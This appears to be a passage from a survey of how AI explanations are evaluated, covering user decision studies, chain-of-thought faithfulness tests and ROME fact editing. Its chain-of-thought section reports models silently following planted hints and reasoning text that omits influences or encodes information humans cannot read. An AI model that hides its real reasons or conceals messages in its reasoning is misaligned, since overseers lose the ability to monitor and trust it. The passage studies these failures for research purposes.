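The empty explanation is probably the most useful addition to studies that hide class names, because it takes little work and tests for the problem directly. Studies that keep the real names should always report the score with class names alone, since the simulator may get much of a high score from the names without any explanation.

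### Choosing between people and language models

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $50 per method and task for Colin and colleagues | About $7 for all 24,560 settings in *ConSim* |
| Prior knowledge | Familiar with everyday objects, but often not with specialist categories | Familiar with many subjects, and may have seen public datasets in training |
| What a gain supports | People like the participants can use the explanations to predict this model | This simulator can use the explanations to predict this model |

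The size of the cost difference depends on how each study is designed. Poché and colleagues' 2026 project used 590 hours on H100s, which are specialized AI chips, partly because it repeated each test many times. A user study can cost far more than $50 per method if the participants have to be doctors.

Prior knowledge is a problem with both human and language-model simulators, but researchers can usually control it more easily with people. Colin and colleagues chose leaves that their participants could not classify. It is harder to find a task about which a language model has no prior knowledge, and to confirm that it has none.

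In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain components of other language models. On six tasks, its explanations often matched those published by human researchers. But Claude showed signs of having memorized the published results for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The matches were therefore weak evidence that its experiments had led it to the right explanations.

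An automated test is most useful for narrowing a long list of methods before a user study. Failing the test is not conclusive either, because a simulator that can already do the task may not use an explanation that would help a person.

Researchers could use a language model to compare twenty ways of displaying the factors in the invented hospital abstract. To support the claim that doctors understand the network, they would then need to test doctors, half of them on patients the network gets wrong. One group of doctors would study the network's predictions alone, a second would also see the real factors, and a third would see shuffled factors instead of the real ones. If the second group predicted the network's output most accurately on new patients, the result would be evidence of interpretability that doesn't depend on the network's three-point gain in accuracy.

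## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

A doctor using the hospital's neural network mainly wants to know whether a patient will return, not what the network will predict. Studies of human decisions therefore compare people's answers with the truth, whereas simulatability tests compare them with the model's output.

### Why a study needs three groups

A decision study needs one group that decides alone, one that sees the model's answer, and one that sees the answer with an explanation. Only the comparison between the two assisted groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

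Suppose nurses working alone are right about 60% of patients, and the network is right about 90%. The nurses can't tell when the network is wrong, so they copy its answer for a random share of patients, *c*, and decide the rest themselves:

team accuracy = *c* × network's accuracy + (1 − *c*) × nurses' accuracy

Nurses who see only the answers copy half of them. Nurses who also see explanations find the network more convincing and copy 80%.

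| Group | Accuracy when the network is right | Accuracy when the network is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With the network's answer | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| With the answer and an explanation | 92% | 12% | 84% |

A paper without the middle group, which sees only the network's answers, would report a 24-point gain from an explainable model. The answers alone account for 15 of those points, and the other 9 come from nurses copying the network more often when they also see explanations. None of the nurses has learned anything about the network. If the network were right about only half of the patients, the same copying would lower the nurses' accuracy from 60% to 55% with answers alone and to 52% with explanations.

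Researchers can detect this by reporting people's accuracy separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the explanation helped nurses recognize the network's mistakes, they would be more accurate on the patients the network got wrong, but here they are less accurate.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple classifier did this with 87% accuracy. Each experimental setup had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews apiece.

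| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heat map of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy only slightly when they didn't see the classifier's answer. Showing them the answer added about 11 points, and showing the heat map with it added about 11 more. A single sentence about the classifier's accuracy helped at least as much as the heat map, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier works. Even a false statement that the classifier was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, improved people's results.

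The heat map's benefit looks much like copying. Participants who saw it agreed with the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed equally often whether the classifier was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2%

The second term covers the reviews in which they rejected a wrong answer. Their actual accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, so the heat map barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

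Lai and Tan also tried a placebo that highlighted random words. It raised agreement to 73.4%, significantly more than the answer alone. The real heat map raised agreement further, which Lai and Tan took as a sign that people found useful information in the word weights. That may be partly true, but people may also have found sensible-looking highlights more persuasive than random ones.

### When people are as accurate as the model

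Copying a model's answers can't raise accuracy much if the model is no better than the people using it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used this fact to design a stricter test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the model alone usually did better than the people it assisted. In one study of blood oxygen during surgery, doctors' AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 with the model's help, but the model alone scored 0.81.

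Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, since most models can output confidence without a separate explanation method.

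On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Copying the model at random would have produced a score between 82% and 84%, so people must have combined its answers with their own judgment. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%. No kind of explanation, including those written by a human expert, significantly improved on showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

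The overall averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's chosen answer made people more likely to accept it. This raised their accuracy when the model was right but, on the beer reviews and logic questions, lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes on their own, so they may have learned to rely on the model less.

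Researchers usually call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, objected to this definition in a 2023 blog post. She argued that someone who correctly judges that the model is more likely to be right than they are should accept its answer. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the decision to accept it was still reasonable. A single accepted mistake is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues' result is more informative because the explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without improving overall accuracy.

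### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

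Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, so a paper can't cite the general success of AI assistance as evidence that its explanations help. The analysis mostly compared different experiments with different tasks, so it doesn't rule out that explanations sometimes help.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on recognizing birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also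 better at judging when to trust the AI.

An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data. The overall pattern was similar, but this time explanations were associated with a larger advantage over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

This result is weak evidence that explanations caused the improvement, although it seems to contradict the earlier result. The baseline is people working without AI, so the advantage includes the benefit of the AI's answers. Systems that provide explanations may also be more accurate or be used for different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

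### Studies in which explanations helped

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 2024 data to find out when explanations might help. They compared results by whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

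Feedback might help people learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the plausible range for their average was −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may account for the results. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and adding explanations still didn't improve decisions more than confidence scores alone did. Feedback doesn't seem to be enough on its own, though some tasks may require it.

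Another approach is to train explanations directly on people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the task of telling whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Their method had three stages:

1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions about texts accompanied by explanations, such as "Look for em dashes."
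2. The researchers trained a small network to predict what people would decide after reading a given text and explanation.
3. They trained a language model to write explanations that this network expected to lead people to the correct answer.

In a later test with 1,277 new participants, people who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, and people who saw the new explanations were right 63.8% of the time. With five other kinds of explanation, accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2%. These included explanations from a model trained to give correct answers itself and from one trained to write explanations that people preferred. In a second task, identifying the party of US politicians from their speeches, the new method raised people's accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

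This is good evidence that training a model for accuracy or for people's preferences doesn't reliably produce useful explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations were more useful than the model's verdict alone, because no group saw only the verdict. The explanations probably conveyed much of that verdict. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with under 40% for the other methods. A participant could do well by following these hints without understanding how the model reached its verdict.

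Two other recent studies did measure people's accuracy with the model's prediction alone, and neither found a benefit from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. After they read the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and went from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right.

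Explanations can still help people decide better than an AI's answers alone. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level. Participants were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with a simulated AI's answers and 74% with both answers and explanations. Only 19 people saw answers without explanations, but the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

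This task may have been different because people could check the explanations against the photo. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had identified, and another showed four plates that it rated as similar. If the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could see the error. In contrast, someone who can't recognize a fake review has little use for a list of the words that led a classifier to flag it.

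### Preferences and performance

Buçinca and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test simplified tasks and people's opinions, two common shortcuts in evaluating explanations. For the simplified task, 183 other participants saw the same photos, with the true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. The table gives the results for the two kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
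|---|---|---|
| Preferred it, simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Predicted the AI correctly, simplified task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred it, real decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People doing the simplified task preferred explanations that showed similar plates, but people making real decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. A team choosing by preference would therefore have picked a different explanation depending on which task it used. Prediction scores were the same for both explanations, so they could not have revealed the difference in mistakes caught.

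Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People asked to predict an AI's answer have to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can ignore them. Participants in the simplified task said the ingredient lists took more thought. Those making real decisions may have skipped that work and accepted the AI's answer.

People can also rate an AI's help as more useful without performing better. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's help had been useful. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert explanations said yes, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points on book reviews and 18 on logic questions, yet the expert explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

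### How a model's accuracy affects ratings

Ratings can also mislead because a more accurate model can make the same kind of explanation seem better. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019) by varying accuracy and explanations separately. Participants labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's answers. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and its answers came with faithful word highlights, random word highlights or no explanation.

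Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how well they understood the system. With random highlights, the average was 3.7 for the 97% classifier and 2.9 for the 76% classifier. The highlights were meaningless in both cases, so they can't account for the difference. Some of the higher rating may have been justified, since accurate classifiers are easier to predict, but crediting it to the explanations would mistake accuracy for interpretability.

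Other studies suggest a similar pattern. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), people reported less trust in a digit classifier and rated its answers as less reasonable when it made more mistakes. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people tended to prefer reasoning text from more accurate language models, though it compared only four combinations of models.

The evidence is less consistent on whether explanations change how accurate a model seems. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, explanations raised the average correctness rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 but hardly changed the ratings of right answers. The explanations showed similar training examples, which may have made the mistakes look understandable. But *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) found that errors in explanations lowered most ratings of a search assistant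 without affecting how correct people thought its answers were. Adding any explanation to Papenmeier and colleagues' most accurate classifier reduced trust in it.

Researchers who want to compare explanations through ratings should therefore keep the model and its answers fixed.

### Better decisions without understanding

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. Researchers must first state which actions are available, what is uncertain and how good each outcome would be. They can then run a randomized experiment to measure how much decisions improve when people see the explanation in addition to the case details and the model's prediction.

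Their framework also explains why explanations can help at all. An explanation *z* is usually calculated from the case details *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*:

*z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*)

A perfectly rational decision-maker who knew how *x* and *ŷ* relate to the outcome would gain nothing from *z*, because *z* adds no information about the case. Real people may benefit because they overlook or misjudge information they already have.

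This gives researchers a way to check whether a task is worth testing:

possible benefit = best score using the case details − best score without them

Suppose 95% of patients never return to hospital, and even a perfect use of their records would predict the outcome correctly for only 96%. Someone who always answers "will not return" is right 95% of the time, so an explanation of those records could add at most one percentage point. We could therefore conclude little about the explanation from a study that found no benefit. Guo and colleagues estimated a possible improvement of about 25% for a decision about chest X-rays, using invented values for the outcomes, which leaves more room for an explanation to help.

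There is a strong case for judging explanations by people's decisions when better decisions are the only goal. If doctors who see an explanation miss fewer sick patients than doctors who see only the prediction, a hospital has a good reason to provide explanations, even if the doctors couldn't describe the model. The hospital should still check whether a cheaper change, such as displaying the model's accuracy, works equally well. If the doctors improved by copying the model's predictions more often, the benefit may also disappear if the model later becomes less accurate.

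Decision scores can also leave out things people care about. A reader of Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the department mistreats women, she might enroll out of indignation. A score that measured only regret would count this as a worse decision, even though it may reflect other values she holds. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly.

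Better decisions are evidence that an explanation is useful, not that people understand the system, even when the score captures everything that matters. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), truthful explanations made people more accurate at a video-search task, but the study found no improvement in how well they predicted the system's answers. The reverse can also happen. People who could predict the apartment-price model's outputs were no better at correcting its large mistakes.

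For the invented hospital abstract, comparing doctors who see the factors with doctors who see only the predictions and confidence scores could support the claim "doctors make better decisions with the factors." The claim that doctors understand the network would still require a simulatability test.

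## Judging reasoning text that raises accuracy

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, often makes the answer more accurate and also reads like an explanation of it. The accuracy gain is evidence that writing the text helps the model, but the text may still omit or misstate what determined the answer. A doctor who sees a correct diagnosis below a page of sensible reasoning could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the reasoning led to the diagnosis.

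### The original claim

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples before asking new questions. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model answered 27. When the examples showed the working, the model wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models, but on one-step problems they helped little or not at all.

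Wei and colleagues listed readability as a benefit separate from accuracy. They called the reasoning text "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model "might have arrived" at an answer, but added that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer "remains an open question". They claimed both accuracy and interpretability without using one to prove the other.

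They also read 50 reasoning texts that preceded correct answers and found 48 of them sound. This shows that the reasoning was usually valid, but not that the model used it to reach its answers.

In one control experiment in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022), the model wrote only a row of dots before answering. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer, when the text could no longer affect it. Accuracy in both cases was about the same as with no reasoning, so the gain depended on what the model wrote before answering, and not only on the extra length.

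Later papers often treat the text as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They estimated that 244 of these papers used chain of thought in a model or dataset and presented it as a source of interpretability. The share was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous vehicles.

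These figures are approximate. GPT-4o classified each paper from a few retrieved passages, using a prompt that began with the claim that chain of thought is not interpretable. It agreed with the researchers on 83 of the 100 papers they labeled by hand. The count also doesn't show how many of the 244 papers tested whether the text was faithful.

### Why useful text can be unfaithful

A standard transformer processes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed number of layers. A model with 50 layers that answers immediately can perform at most 50 layers of computation in a row. If it writes 100 tokens first, and each depends on the ones before, the limit rises to:

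50 × 101 = 5,050 layers in a row

The model can also use internal results from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. While it writes a sentence about a patient's kidneys, it could be computing something about the patient's previous admissions that never appears in the text. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly reward the model for making the text complete.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's written reasoning can't fully explain its answer. The model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13. A few lines later it uses 13 and gets the right perimeter, without mentioning a correction. Someone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer.

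Dots allow less extra computation than words do. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through a written token, and a dot is the same whatever the result was. A row of dots therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't let it carry out a longer chain of steps. The models that Wei and colleagues tested also had no special training in using dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) examine the effect of such training in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a paper on what they call "hidden computation".

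### Training on false reasoning

Another way to separate usefulness from meaning is to train a model on wrong reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) did this by training new transformers on mazes, their solutions, and traces that recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm. According to a summary in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a paper from the same research group, accuracy held up when the training data paired mazes with traces from other mazes, and the correctness of a model's solution was only loosely related to the validity of its trace.

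Bhambri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions about short texts. For example, a model reads a list of someone's jobs and has to say where he worked while he was also at a certain university. A correct trace names the type of question and the relevant fact, and an incorrect trace gets both wrong. Every training example ended with the correct answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on new questions:

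| Questions | Model | Trained on answers only | With correct traces | With incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events (CoTemp QA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events (CoTemp QA) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events (CoTemp QA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
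| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces led to higher accuracy than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in four. So false reasoning isn't generally better for accuracy, but a model can learn to write it and still answer well. In one case, the smaller Llama model cited a job from February 1959 as the relevant fact for a question about 1965, then correctly named a museum where the man had worked from 1964 to 1975. A reader who trusted the trace because the answer was right would be misled about which job was relevant.

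Bhambri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from a statistical test that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. The test's failure to find a connection doesn't show that none exists, and for one of the two models the result was fairly close to the significance threshold. The experiment shows that accurate answers can accompany false reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately trained these models to write false traces.

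### The trace-rating study

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured both how useful traces were for training and how readable people found them. They used the questions about overlapping events and four kinds of trace:

- the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, which is often long and rambling
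- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answer, which GPT-4o-mini wrote with R1's reasoning in front of it
- correct traces that a program generated by extracting the relevant facts

The researchers trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of reasoning text. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The correct traces gave lower accuracy than R1's traces, the summaries or the explanations.

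For each kind of trace, 25 people recruited online each read five questions with answers and traces. They rated statements about each trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and at the end rated how demanding the task had been.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
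| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

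In this experiment, someone who chose training traces by the accuracy they produced would usually have picked the kind that people found least interpretable. The most readable traces produced the lowest accuracy.

The study asked participants to rate the traces but never to predict a model's output, so their answers measure how well they felt they understood. The paper also uses "faithfulness" to mean that a trace has no gaps and agrees with the facts in the question, not that it matches what a model computed. All the questions came from one dataset and needed only one or two facts to answer, so long reasoning may have seemed especially tedious.

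The study also does not show that R1's traces were useful because they were hard to read. They differed from the other traces in length, style and content. Testing a scrambled version of R1's traces, with the length unchanged, would have helped separate these explanations.

The reporting is also careless in places. The abstract lists 100 participants, but the introduction lists 125, in five groups of 25. The paper calls its fractional ratings medians, although the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number. These problems probably don't reverse the result, because the gap between R1's traces and the rest is large on nearly every measure.

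### Planting a hint

The most common test of whether reasoning text is faithful has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check how often the text in those cases mentions the hint.

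faithfulness score = switched answers whose text mentions the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

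In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length on questions that included a hint. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most of these cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning text that the hint had affected the answer.

Scores for more recent models vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints based on a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

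A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model had written down. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but a final answer may leave it out because it is shorter than the reasoning text.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

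Claude models follow wrong hints less often than they used to, which leaves fewer cases to score. Some companies also release only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the original text mentioned the hint. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

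### Incomplete text and altered text

A text that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text can include everything that influenced a large network. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those texts.

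One test replaces the whole reasoning text with "..." and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Another test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the texts that the researchers could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

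These results show that the text often affected the answer, but not that it gave the real reasons. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the text would pass the test. The text would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the professor had influenced the answer.

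Zaman and Srivastava also generated many texts for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90% with 16 texts. They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. But a high figure is possible even if mentions are rare. If each text had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is:

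1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

Someone who reads a single text would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Extra texts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes recent attempts to check the tests themselves, for instance with tasks where the output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place.

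Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested individual steps without altering them. They reran small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in their solutions to math problems and calculated:

importance of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

In one solution, two steps looked almost alike because both considered whether there was a mistake. One did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the measurements would allow. A reader who can follow every step may therefore still not know which ones determined the answer.

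Du and colleagues also found that the larger models, and the one that reasoned at length, more often had a good chance of success before the first step. They infer that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because every rerun from the start included new reasoning. A model that always gets a long multiplication right by writing out the steps would have a high chance of success from the start, even if it could never do the multiplication without writing them out.

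### When a task requires written steps

Defenders of reasoning text reply that hint tests are too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, so its text can omit the professor. But some tasks need more consecutive steps than a model's layers can perform in one pass. The model must then pass intermediate results through the text, because written tokens are the only route from its last layer back to its first.

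Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning occurred mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot replicated this in 2026 with 11 models from six families. The models followed hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above baseline when the hints were simple, but close to baseline when using the hints required computation.

Accuracy can be good evidence in such cases. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems when it answers immediately, 12% after writing dots and 90% after writing out its reasoning. The large gain over dots would show that the model needs the content of the text. Wei and colleagues' controls showed this pattern on GSM8K for models from 2022.

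A gain in accuracy would not show that the model uses the reasoning text the way a reader would assume. Researchers can test this by changing an intermediate result in the text and comparing the model's answer with the one they predicted. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It writes that the hypotenuse is 13 and answers 30. If researchers change the 13 to 14 and the model answers 31, it has probably used the number as a reader would expect. If it still answers 30, the written number may not affect its answer.

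Even when a model needs its reasoning text to reach an answer, the text may not show everything that influenced the answer. Suppose a language model adds up a patient's risk score in writing because it can't do the sum otherwise. A remark in the records that the patient is "difficult" could still affect which symptoms the model includes, without any written steps. A doctor who checked the sum would not find this bias, even though the model relied on the sum. Roger and Greenblatt have also shown that models can encode information in reasoning text in ways human readers can't interpret.

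Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat internal processing without writing a token each time. The news site Forkast reports that Astra's traces are significantly less legible than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers whose argument relies on a task requiring written steps should therefore test their own model with and without them, since a result from an older model may no longer apply.

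## Judging claims that rest on successful edits

Researchers who study a network's internals often test their conclusions by editing the network. They reason in four steps:

1. Find a place in the network that seems to hold a fact or produce a behavior.
2. Edit the network at that place.
3. Check that the output changes as hoped.
4. Conclude that they found the right place.

Step 3 is a performance result, since it measures how well the edit works. Step 4 is an interpretability claim about what the unedited network does. Inferring step 4 from step 3 requires assuming that a similar edit elsewhere would have failed. Suppose engineers edit the part of the hospital network that they think links kidney disease to readmission, and the predicted risk for kidney patients falls. If edits to fifty other parts would have lowered it just as much, the engineers have no reason to think they found the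 right part.

### Tracing and editing a fact

The best-known example comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save its internal activations.
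2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation.

effect of the activation = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject.

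To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key *k*, which represents the Space Needle, into a value that carries information about it. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME searches for a value *v* that produces this answer, then changes the matrix so that the key gives *v*. In simplified form:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

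Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, while keys at right angles to *k* keep their old values. The full method also limits interference with other common keys.

ROME edits facts well. In tests with false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. Edits generalized best when made in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, roughly where tracing had found strong effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that these layers store facts.

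But the formula works for any matrix, including one that stored no information about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* store a fact, not that it stored that fact before the edit.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

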